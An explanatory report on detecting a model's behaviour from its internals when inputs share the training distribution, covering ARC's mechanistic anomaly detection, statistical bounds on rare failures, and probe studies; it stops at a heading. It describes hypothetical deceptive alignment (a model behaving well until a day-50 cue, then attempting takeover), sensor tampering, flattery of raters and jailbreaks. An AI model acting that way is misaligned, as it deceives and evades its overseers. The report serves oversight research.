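# Detecting a model's behaviour from its internals when new inputs come from the training distribution

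## What is being detected, and what does "no distribution shift" assume?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Many researchers in the field hope to use a model's internals to detect when it is doing something that its outputs don't reveal. This is hard, partly because a model in use receives inputs unlike those in its training data. So researchers also study a simpler version of the problem, in which every new input comes from the same distribution as the training data.

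Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the mathematics of AI safety. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu described the simple version of the problem, in which samples keep coming from one distribution forever and the model does something terrible on perhaps one in a billion or one in a trillion of them. The question is whether anyone can stop it. Paul Christiano (2022), ARC's founder, thinks this version is already difficult and useful to solve. He wrote in the comments on his post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that researchers are unlikely to say much about distribution shift before they have solved it.

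### Distributions, samples and shifts

A probability distribution over inputs gives every possible input a probability. Some distributions have an exact formula. For example, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) feed their networks lists of numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of inputs to a commercial chatbot. An ARC researcher notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that such a distribution is often defined only implicitly, through a large number of examples.

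The training distribution, D, is the distribution that produced the training examples. Samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn from D and, once D is known, seeing some of them does not help predict the others. The probability of drawing x₁, x₂, …, x_N is then the product D(x₁) · D(x₂) · … · D(x_N). Independence is required only between inputs, so a set of sentences can be i.i.d. even though the words within each sentence depend heavily on each other.

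Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) attributes the gap between networks' good benchmark results and their worse performance in use to small, often imperceptible changes in images. The shift can also be an obvious one, such as a change in date, when a model whose training data stop in 2023 is given inputs from 2024. Filan imagines a system that checks each day whether day 50 has come, behaves well until then, and afterwards tries to take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the check gives the same answer on every training input.

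A novel input does not by itself imply a distribution shift, though. Filan also asked about an AI journalist that has to report on a coup which starts and fizzles out within a day. The first million samples may contain nothing like it. But if the process that generates news has stayed the same, the coup is a rare but ordinary draw from D. "No distribution shift" therefore allows surprising inputs but fixes how often they occur.

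### Weights, activations and access

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. In the simple networks that Wu and colleagues study, the whole model is

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ( W⁽²⁾ φ( W⁽¹⁾x ) ) … ).

Each W is a table of numbers called weights, and φ is a simple function applied to one number at a time, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input. A network with four hidden layers of 256 units, one of the sizes in their experiments, has 5 × 256² = 327,680 weights and produces 4 × 256 = 1,024 hidden activations per input. Language models have a more complicated layout, but they also have fixed weights and activations that change with the input.

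Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights and activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access because it allows them to attack a model more strongly and interpret it more thoroughly.

Christiano argues that the weights "screen off" the training process, meaning that once they are known, it should be possible in principle to explain any behaviour of the model from the weights and the input distribution, without reference to how training produced them. This claim concerns only whether an explanation exists, and researchers may still be unable to find it. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that they will probably have to watch the training process as well, because finished weights could in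 the worst case be too scrambled for anyone to analyse.

### The exact setting

The researcher has:

- a trained model M, whose weights no longer change;
- a very large number N of i.i.d. samples from D;
- one fresh sample x*, also from D, which played no part in training M or in fitting the detector;
- all of M's weights, and its activations on any input the researcher cares to run.

A behaviour is a property of what the model does on an input, written as a function B with B(x) = 1 when the property holds on input x and 0 otherwise. Its base rate p is the probability that B(x) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

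It matters that the inputs are new because a model can memorise its training examples, and a detector can overfit the samples used to build it. Success on old samples may then be weak evidence of success on new ones.

These conditions rule out anyone choosing x* to cause trouble, and they rule out changes in the input distribution over time. They also weaken the standard story of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal, then misbehaves once it can get away with it. Such a model needs a cue for when to switch. Without a shift, any cue that can appear in x* had the same chance of appearing in each of the N samples, so the day-50 trick does not work. But the conditions still allow a model that reacts to a cue found in one input in a trillion.

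### The diamond in the vault

The main example in this literature, also used in the sections below, first appeared in ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Christiano's 2022 follow-up post for ARC uses it to introduce the search for unusual mechanisms. A diamond sits in a vault monitored by cameras, and a model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will record over the next hour. The owner can choose a security plan by feeding each option to the model and picking one for which the predicted video shows the diamond still in place.

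Different events can produce the same video. The diamond may have stayed where it was, or a robber may have swapped it for a fake between two frames, or tampered with the cameras so that they keep showing a diamond. A good predictor gets the video right in all three cases, so its output is the same in each.

The hope is that the model's internals differ between an undisturbed diamond and a hacked camera. A steady picture of a diamond involves millions of pixels and several camera angles that agree with one another, so a model does not predict it by luck, and something in the computation must produce it. For an undisturbed diamond, this might be a part of the model that tracks stable objects. For a hacked camera, it would presumably be a part that tracks the hack. The tag page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) describes the open problem of how to train the predictor to report tampering that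 it "knows" about. Xu explained to Filan that the diamond always stands for a human being who is alive and well.

The example fits the no-shift setting because, as Christiano notes, tampering can have some small probability under D even if the owner's training set contains none. All N samples can then be clean while x*, drawn from the same distribution, contains a hacked camera.

### Three tasks

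"Detection" can mean at least three things here, and a method that does one of them may be useless for the others.

Task (a) is to decide whether a behaviour that people can label occurs on x*. The researcher has the samples and their labels B(x₁), …, B(x_N), and must guess B(x*). In the vault, somebody would have to inspect the diamond and the cameras after each of many episodes and record whether there was tampering. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could then learn to predict that label. Success means few errors over repeated draws of x*, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately. Separate counts are important for rare behaviours because, if p is one in a million, a detector that never raises the alarm is right 99.9999% of the time but misses every case.

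Task (b) is to estimate how often a behaviour occurs on D. There is no x* in it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the standard statement: take a model M, an input distribution D and a checker C, which is a computable test that returns 1 or 0 for any output, and estimate

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ] for x drawn from D,

even when this probability is too small to show up in ordinary sampling. The checker can be fairly rich. ARC's own illustration is "M writes buggy code", made precise as a second language model answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs.

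When p is large, task (b) can be done by running the model on random inputs and counting hits. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) works with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, where counting fails. ARC, working in the same range, allowed its methods about 65,000 runs of the model. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, that many random inputs contain 0.66 hits on average, and at 10⁻⁹ only about one batch of that size in 15,000 would contain any. At these rates, an estimate has to be judged by its ratio to the true probability. An estimate of zero for a true rate of 10⁻⁹ has a tiny absolute error, but it is useless to someone planning ten billion runs, who should expect about ten hits.

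In the vault, a checker that sees only the video can tell how often the model predicts an empty pedestal, but not how often it predicts a diamond *because of tampering*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* raises a related worry that a model smarter than its checker could find catastrophic outputs to which the checker gives a low score.

Task (c) is to decide whether the output on x* arose by the usual mechanism, meaning the part of the model's computation that normally produces such an output. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The owner of the vault has many samples on which the model predicts a diamond, believes the diamond is really there in all or nearly all of them, and has no labelled examples of tampering. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input x*, the owner wants to know whether it does so for the normal reason. Christiano formalises this by combining the model and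 the property of interest into a single function f, which gives a number for each input. He then asks how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f over D comes from the same causes that make f vary on the training set.

Ordinary anomaly detection is older and simpler. Xu's example is a widget factory that measures every widget and throws out those several standard deviations from the average. Task (c) looks for inputs that the model handles abnormally, which can include innocuous samples from D. The model can also handle a strange input normally. For example, a model that has learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen.

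Simple examples show what "different mechanisms" could mean. A circuit that outputs 1 when A or B is true can do so because of A or because of B. A less obvious example is an old test for primes, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every x, but so do a few composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Christiano calls this a coincidence. For a language model, he suggests a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not have the answer, or it may have the answer but predict that the character doesn't know it.

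Success is much less clearly defined for task (c) than for the other two. Roughly, a detector should flag x* if and only if the mechanism is new. But "mechanism" has no settled definition, and *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

The tasks overlap. A perfect answer to (a) on every input would give (b) by averaging, provided that the behaviour is common enough to appear in the samples. An answer to (b) helps much less with (a). If the owner learns that tampering happens once in a million episodes, they have reason to worry less about x*, but they are no better at recognising the bad episode when it comes. Task (c) needs no labels for the bad behaviour, but an alarm only means that something is unfamiliar, so somebody still has to find out whether it is a theft.

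### Why not just run the model?

The researcher has x* and can run M on it, which is enough to detect many behaviours. ARC's experiments on rare outputs concern single tokens (words or pieces of words), and ARC admits that anyone worried about a particular token could block it with a filter. Reading activations adds little when a reliable check on the output takes little compute and can run before the output does any harm.

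However, some outputs, such as the predicted video of the diamond, can't be judged by looking at them, no matter how carefully. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that people who select plans by predicted measurements may end up selecting for sensor corruption if that is easier than achieving the real goal. In Xu's extreme example, a last survivor shut in a box has access to every sensor ever built and still can't tell whether the rest of humanity is alive. Current systems have milder versions of this problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) suggests that language models may learn to flatter because flattery sways the people who rate their answers without their noticing. Their ratings would then be a poor guide to what the model is doing.

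The other reason is that some behaviours are too harmful to wait for. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* observes that training for good average performance can fail to control rare and very harmful events, and that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly for them. Scale makes this worse, since a model may run on far more inputs after release than it was trained on. A failure with probability one in a billion per run has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a billion independent runs, and about a 99.995% chance in ten billion. If even one failure is unacceptable, the developer has to estimate the probability before any has occurred, and so without examples.

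None of this guarantees that the model's internals represent the tampering. If they don't, a probe has nothing to find. Christiano is less worried about that case because he thinks a model that doesn't understand what is happening will tend to predict the video wrongly, and its developers can then train it on the new data.

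## Why is this considered the easiest case, and what does a very large training set guarantee?

Any method that handles distribution shift must also work when the shift is zero, so the no-shift case can't be harder than the general one. It is easier in practice because the researcher can learn what future inputs will be like from past ones. Whatever holds across a large enough set of samples from the training distribution D will also very nearly hold across future inputs.

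### What the assumption simplifies

A large sample from D gives a precise estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose it occurs on 20,000 of a million fresh samples, or 2%. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10⁶), about 0.014 percentage points, so the base rate on D is very probably between 1.97% and 2.03%. The next input x* has the same chance of showing the behaviour if it also comes from D. If the distribution has shifted, the estimate might not apply.

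The 2% figure is an average over D, though, and it applies to x* only before anyone has looked at it. If x* turns out to be a report of a coup, the right probability may be far from that average, because coup reports are too rare in D to affect it much. To learn the rate for coup reports, the researcher needs plenty of them among the samples.

A detector's error rates carry over in the same way. Suppose the behaviour has a base rate of one in 10,000, and a researcher tests a finished detector on a million labelled samples that nobody used to build it. About 100 of them show the behaviour. Say the detector catches 95 of these and raises 1,000 false alarms on the rest. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, with very little uncertainty. Its miss rate is 5%, but with only 100 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Only about 9% of the alarms are real. Since these rates hold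 for later inputs from D, the owner can decide in advance whether the detector is worth running and how many people they need to follow up its alarms.

The assumption also helps researchers explain the model. A part of the model that becomes active on one input in a million has a chance of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of staying inactive through a billion samples. So the mechanisms that matter on D have almost certainly been active somewhere in the data, where a researcher could in principle study them, though they may also go unnoticed. If the distribution shifts, a mechanism that was inactive on every sample can determine the model's behaviour, as the check for day 50 does in Filan's example.

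Finally, a detector should raise fewer false alarms about good behaviour when inputs come from D. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, an AI that later stops a robber in a clever new way keeps the diamond safe by an unfamiliar mechanism, and a detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering. ARC calls this problem severe. It also expects some false alarms on inputs from D, but describes these as "quantitatively mild" and manageable.

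### Christiano's case for starting here

In the comments on ARC's 2022 post, Christiano explained why he wanted to work on the simple case first. A reader, Vaniver, had objected that people will typically want AI to do things for unusual reasons. Someone who asks for a safe cancer cure can't insist that it work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but can stay healthy for a different one. A camera normally shows a healthy patient because there is one in front of it, and this should remain true however new the drug is. He pointed to a possible strategy for telling the two apart, but said he was more confident in the choice of research focus than in that strategy.

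He thinks the simple case has to come first partly because it is difficult. He also thinks that the two problems he has in mind, eliciting latent knowledge and deceptive alignment, capture at least some of the central difficulties of alignment even without a distribution shift, and that the general approach is plausible enough to pursue.

If the approach fails, he thinks it will most likely be because researchers cannot define what they mean by an explanation, or cannot find explanations for the behaviours that matter. Both obstacles exist even without a distribution shift, so they would show up in the simplest setting, which strengthens the case for starting there. However, a solution found there might not survive a shift. For example, it might depend on measured error rates, which a shift makes unreliable. Someone who thinks that most of the danger comes from unfamiliar inputs could accept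 the argument and still expect most of the work to remain after the simplest case is solved.

Christiano lists deceptive alignment among the problems that remain without a distribution shift. A deceptive model then has no cue that sets later inputs apart from training inputs, but ARC's report on tail risk explains that it can misbehave without one. Because the model runs for much longer in use than in training, a constant, very low rate of misbehaviour can easily produce no incident in training and still make one likely eventually.

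### What follows from seeing no occurrences

Suppose a researcher checks n fresh samples and finds the behaviour on none of them. Each sample avoids the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and the samples are independent, so

Pr[no occurrence in n samples] = (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

At p = 3/n, the right-hand side is e⁻³, or just under 0.05. Any behaviour with a frequency above 3/n therefore had less than a 5% chance of being absent from the sample, so the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n.

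Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a serious complication themselves. The paper gives the formula for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a smaller one.

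The 95% describes the procedure of always drawing this conclusion after a clean sample. When p is above 3/n, researchers who follow it will be wrong less than one time in twenty. The 3 is about the natural logarithm of 20, so the bound rises slowly as the required confidence increases. For a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, it is 13.8/n.

Sample size makes a much bigger difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. A clean run of 1,000 queries only shows that p is at most 0.3%, which would allow up to three million occurrences a day at a billion queries a day. A clean run of a billion samples lowers the bound to three in a billion, or three occurrences a day.

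The n in these formulas is the number of samples that somebody has checked. If the vault's owner has a billion recorded episodes but inspected the diamond after only 10,000 of them, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and the remaining recordings don't improve it. If the check catches only a fraction c of the true cases, the bound becomes 3/(cn), which is 300/n for a check that catches one case in a hundred. The guarantee therefore only covers behaviours that people can recognise. If tampering leaves a perfect picture of a diamond, a check of the video has c = 0, and no number of clean videos gives any bound.

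Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input may lead to a harmful answer on one run and a refusal on the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They found many queries where this was small but not zero, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that the model refused on most attempts. The rule of three still works if p is the elicitation probability averaged over D and the researcher runs each sample once. But a rate of one in a billion can then mean that one query in a billion always causes harm, or that every query causes harm once in a billion runs. A sample with no harmful outputs can't distinguish these cases, which matters to a developer because blocking the bad queries only works in the first case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language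 Model Output Distributions* criticises current safety evaluations for focusing on which inputs lead to harm and ignoring the randomness of the outputs.

### The very next input

A different question is how likely the researcher is to check n samples, find nothing, and then meet the behaviour on x*. By independence, the probability is

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

This probability is small when p is small, because the behaviour is then unlikely to occur on x*, and when p is large, because the behaviour would almost certainly have occurred earlier. It is highest in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = np, so the maximum is at p = 1/(n + 1). Berend and Kontorovich (2011) prove in *The Missing Mass Problem* that even there the probability is below 1/(en), where e is about 2.718.

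For a billion samples, this probability is less than 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound holds for any p and requires no confidence level, but it applies to the whole process, from drawing the samples to meeting x*. Once a researcher has a clean sample, the chance that x* shows the behaviour is p, whatever its value.

The result extends to many behaviours at once. Suppose every input falls into one of k types, where type i has probability pᵢ. The types could be topics, or different mechanisms that lead to the same output. The expected probability that x* belongs to a type missing from the sample, which Berend and Kontorovich call the expected missing mass, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. Each term is below 1/(en), so the sum is below k/(en). Berend and Kontorovich show that when n is larger than k, no bound that holds for every distribution can be much lower. With 1,000 types and a billion samples,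 the expected missing mass is below 4 × 10⁻⁷.

If inputs come in a billion equally likely types, about 37% of new inputs will belong to a type that a sample of a billion doesn't contain. ARC's 2022 post describes a model with a billion equally important ways of representing that objects stay where they are. Each one is as rare as a one-in-a-billion theft, but together they account for nearly everything the model does. The claim that important mechanisms have already been active in the data is therefore safe for common mechanisms, but can fail for a large collection of rare ones.

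If the number of types has no limit, there is no general guarantee of how quickly the missing mass shrinks. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of numbers falling towards zero, however slowly, there is some distribution whose expected missing mass stays above it at every sample size. Expected missing mass still falls towards zero as the sample grows, but nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough.

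The researcher can still estimate the missing mass from the sample. The Good–Turing estimator counts the types that occur exactly once and divides by the sample size. If a million samples contain 2,000 such types, roughly 0.2% of fresh inputs will belong to a type that isn't in the sample. The same estimate for mechanisms would be very useful, and it requires no labels for good and bad. But researchers would first need to decide when two inputs use the same mechanism, and they have no agreed way to do that.

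### A trillion later inputs

The bounds get much weaker when the model handles many more inputs than the researcher checked. The table shows this for n = 10⁹ checked samples and 10¹² later inputs, all from D.

| Base rate p | Chance of absence from the sample | Chance of absence, then occurrence on the next input | Expected occurrences in 10¹² later inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00005 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10,000 |
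| 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.90 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 10 |

If the behaviour occurs with probability p = 10⁻¹¹ per input, it will almost certainly be absent from a billion samples and from the next input. But over a trillion inputs it should occur about ten times, and the chance that it never occurs is about one in 22,000.

The probability of a clean sample of n inputs followed by at least one occurrence in m later inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ). For m = 1, the case above, this is always below 1/(en). At the worst value of p for each m, the probability is 25% when m = n, 72% when m is ten times n, and 99% when m is a thousand times n. So a clean sample gives strong protection for the next input, moderate protection for another batch of the same size, and practically none for a thousand such batches.

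Jones and colleagues make the same point about safety testing. They assume that evaluation and deployment queries have the same distribution, and note that evaluation can still miss failures because deployment involves orders of magnitude more queries.

For most behaviours this hardly matters. Ten wrong answers in a trillion is an excellent record if each one costs a hundred dollars. Let C be the cost of one occurrence and v the value of an ordinary use of the model. After n clean samples, the expected cost per input is at most 3C/n, at 95% confidence, so it can exceed v only if C is greater than nv/3. With a billion samples and uses worth one cent each, the threshold is about $3.3 million. Below it, the benefits of using the model outweigh the expected cost of the behaviour, even at the highest rate the bound allows.

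The harm a failure does also depends on whether the developer can learn from the first case. Christiano suggests that if a detector flags a deceptive act in time, the developer can shut the system down and retrain it on the input that caused the act. He adds that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic or because nobody can judge the flagged case properly. Retraining also cannot undo irreversible harm from the first case.

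ARC's tail risk report reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It calls a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable rather than catastrophic. For catastrophic behaviour in this sense, a bound of three in a billion is too weak if the model will be used a trillion times, because it allows up to 3,000 expected occurrences. Limiting the expected number to one would take about three trillion clean samples.

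Another reason to care about failures that random sampling can't find, given by Hilton (2025) in *Low probability estimation*, is that they may become much more likely after a distribution shift. This reason doesn't apply in the simple case, where a rare behaviour stays just as rare. There, a rare behaviour matters only if the model is used a very large number of times or the behaviour would do very great harm.

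### Why the samples have to be held out

All of these calculations assume that the model is fixed before the researcher draws the samples. This holds for held-out samples, which the developer never uses for training, but not for the training examples, because training adjusts the weights to make the model do well on those particular examples.

An extreme example is a model that stores all n training inputs in a table. It answers correctly when an input is in the table and does something terrible otherwise. The terrible behaviour never occurs on the training set, so carelessly applying the rule of three would give p ≤ 3/n. But if D has so many possible inputs that repeats are rare, the true value of p is close to 1. A handful of held-out samples would reveal the error.

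Real models memorise some of their training data, though they aren't lookup tables. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model can store by training models on random strings of bits. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached this capacity. With still larger datasets, they memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns.

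This suggests that a very large training set reduces the problem. A model with 1.5 billion weights would have room for about 5.4 billion bits, or only 5.4 bits per example for a billion training examples. But a model may not divide its memory equally among examples. The same capacity could hold five million examples of 1,000 bits each in full, and these might include the rare, odd cases that a safety researcher most wants to learn from.

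Uniform convergence is a way to get a guarantee from the training examples themselves. It uses a bound that holds simultaneously for every model that training could have produced, so the bound also holds for the model that training did produce, however that model was selected.

Suppose there are H possible models. For any one of them whose rate of the behaviour is above ε, the chance of a clean training set is at most e^(−εn). The chance that *any* such model has a clean training set is therefore at most H · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

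p ≤ (ln H + 3) / n.

Using training data instead of held-out data adds the term ln H to the bound, and this term is enormous for neural networks. One of the small networks that Wu and colleagues studied has 327,680 weights. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, there are 2^5,242,880 possible settings, and ln H is about 3.6 million. With a billion clean training examples, the bound is 0.36%. With a billion clean held-out samples, it would be three in a billion, which is more than a million times smaller. For a language model with 100 billion weights, ln H is about 1.1 trillion, so the bound is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, unless there are more than 1.1 trillion independent training examples.

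To close the gap, a theorist would have to show that training can reach only a very small fraction of these models. Getting within a factor of two of the held-out bound would require narrowing the set to about 20 models. More refined bounds replace ln H with a term that grows with the length of the trained model's shortest description, so simpler models get a smaller penalty. This helps if the model compresses well. But even if every weight needed only 3.6 bits instead of 16, the bound would improve by a factor of about four, while the small network needs an improvement of a factor of a million.

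Held-out data avoids the difficulty, and a researcher can reuse it to some extent. Picking the best of 1,000 finished detectors by testing them all on the same held-out set adds the same kind of penalty, but here it is only ln 1,000, or 6.9. If the chosen detector made no errors in n tests, its error rate is at most 9.9/n. The list of candidates must be complete before testing starts, because a researcher who keeps adjusting a detector in response to its mistakes on the held-out set is in effect training the detector on that set.

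These bounds depend on the held-out samples and the later inputs sharing a distribution, not on where the training examples came from. A model trained on completely different data would probably perform worse, but the researcher could measure how much worse, and the measurement would hold for the later inputs.

Memorisation can also cause errors in a detector that learns what is normal from the model's activations on training examples. The model may recall the answer to a training example but have to work out the answer to a fresh input, so the detector could flag harmless fresh inputs as abnormal simply because they are new to the model. It is safer to fit the detector on one held-out set and measure its errors on another. This is easy when samples are plentiful, except that for a rare behaviour both sets need enough labelled cases of it.

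## How well do detectors that read a model's activations work on fresh samples?

Researchers can use held-out samples to measure how often a detector errs, but the error rate may still be high. When people can label the behaviour, researchers usually train a linear probe, and in published tests these probes often make few errors on fresh samples from their training distribution. Detectors built without labelled examples of the bad behaviour are less reliable.

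### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations at one layer by a weight and adds up the results. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The procedure is typical:

1. Collect labelled inputs. Tsatsos used 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at one layer. One of the models in the study produces 3,584 numbers per token there, which Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.
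3. Put these numbers on a common scale, by subtracting each one's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Find the weights w and an offset b. A prompt with activations a gets the score s = w · a + b, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into an estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe. Logistic regression, the standard method, chooses w and b so that the correct labels come out as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
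5. Choose a threshold and raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe costs almost nothing.

A probe can easily overfit its training prompts. With 3,584 numbers per prompt and only 450 prompts, some choice of w and b will almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on held-out prompts.

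Once the researcher has fixed the weights and the threshold, the probe's error rate on held-out samples also applies to later inputs from D, regardless of what the probe responds to. A probe that reacts to the word "bomb" has the same guarantee as one that reacts to harmful intent if both make the same number of errors on the held-out set.

Many studies report a probe's AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen example with the behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

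### Results with and without a shift

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts on seven language models. They mixed harmless prompts from one public collection with malicious prompts from another, trained a simple classifier on most of the mixture and tested it on the remaining 20%. Accuracy on malicious prompts fell from nearly perfect in that test to below 50% on prompts from collections not used in training, and to almost zero for some models.

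Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, training probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero on any given input. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Kantamneni and colleagues expected these features to help probes, particularly when data are scarce or the inputs shift. With plenty of data and no shift, adding feature-based probes to a researcher's options made results slightly worse on average. The feature-based probes also tended to do worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight shifted test sets.

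In one of these failures, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences because the feature did not activate at all on the French phrase.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and deliberately made every main test set different from the training data. One type, the attention probe, learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. When the team included long prompts in the training data, the same type of probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as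 much.

| Study and measure | Little or no shift | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: accuracy in spotting malicious prompts | 98.8–100% | 0–43% on new malicious prompts, 79–95% on new harmless ones |
| Kantamneni and colleagues: AUC of the "living room" feature | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Kramár and colleagues: long attacks missed by an attention probe | 1.3% | 88% |

The last row is the most informative about the assumption, since only the training data change while the type of probe and the test prompts stay the same. The activations already contained the information needed to spot long attacks, but training on short prompts did not require the probe to use it.

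Some tasks remain hard even without a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues also trained probes on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution. Their best probes had a median AUC of about 0.98 and logistic regression about 0.95, but on a dataset of everyday moral judgements logistic regression reached only 0.83. Their own linear probe did far worse than logistic regression overall, with a median of 0.81, although the two have much the same form. They attribute this to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. A poor score may therefore result from how the probe was trained, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

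### Would reading the text do as well?

Low error rates don't show that detection required the model's internals. Wang and colleagues gave the same prompts to a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. In tests without a distribution shift, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

GPT-4o, another language model, then turned malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. So the probes had learned mostly how malicious prompts are phrased.

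A probe that relies on phrasing will keep working if D stays the same, because malicious requests will keep that phrasing. But the near-perfect scores may be a poor guide to how well probes work on other distributions, even when each probe is trained and tested on the same distribution. In these datasets the harmless and malicious prompts came from different collections, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the collection. In a real stream of requests, both kinds may come from similar people writing in the same style, and a probe trained and tested on that stream could make many more errors.

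Tsatsos made this shortcut harder by using prompts from XSTest, a test suite in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. Tsatsos kept related prompts together when splitting the data, so the probes were tested on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on, which is a mild shift from the training distribution. On prompts from two other sources, the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

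The text-only classifiers in these comparisons had to learn about language from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, whereas a probe builds on what the language model has already learned. A very large training set should narrow this gap. The text and the model's fixed weights determine the activations, so a text classifier with enough capacity and labelled data could in principle learn any rule a probe implements. The probe's advantage is that it needs fewer labels and much less computing.

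To measure the saving in cost, Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini models to judge the same prompts from the text alone. On a weighted average of nine error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0% and the team's chosen probe 2.6%. The uncertainties are wide, so the two may be equally good, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the team let the probe decide clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% or so to Flash, the error rate was lower than either achieved alone.

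Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes only with other methods that use activations, but one of their tasks shows how a probe can succeed for a trivial reason. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop and the human samples in a space.

The case for reading activations is stronger for deception. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, argue that monitoring text has not been enough because models sometimes deceive strategically or change their behaviour during evaluation. They add that probes for such behaviour can also fail under distribution shift. Across ten evaluation datasets, they got better results on new data by restricting probes to a few directions in the activations, which they found by prompting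 a model to play harmful and harmless characters. Their work addresses distribution shift, which this report assumes is absent.

### When almost every alarm is false

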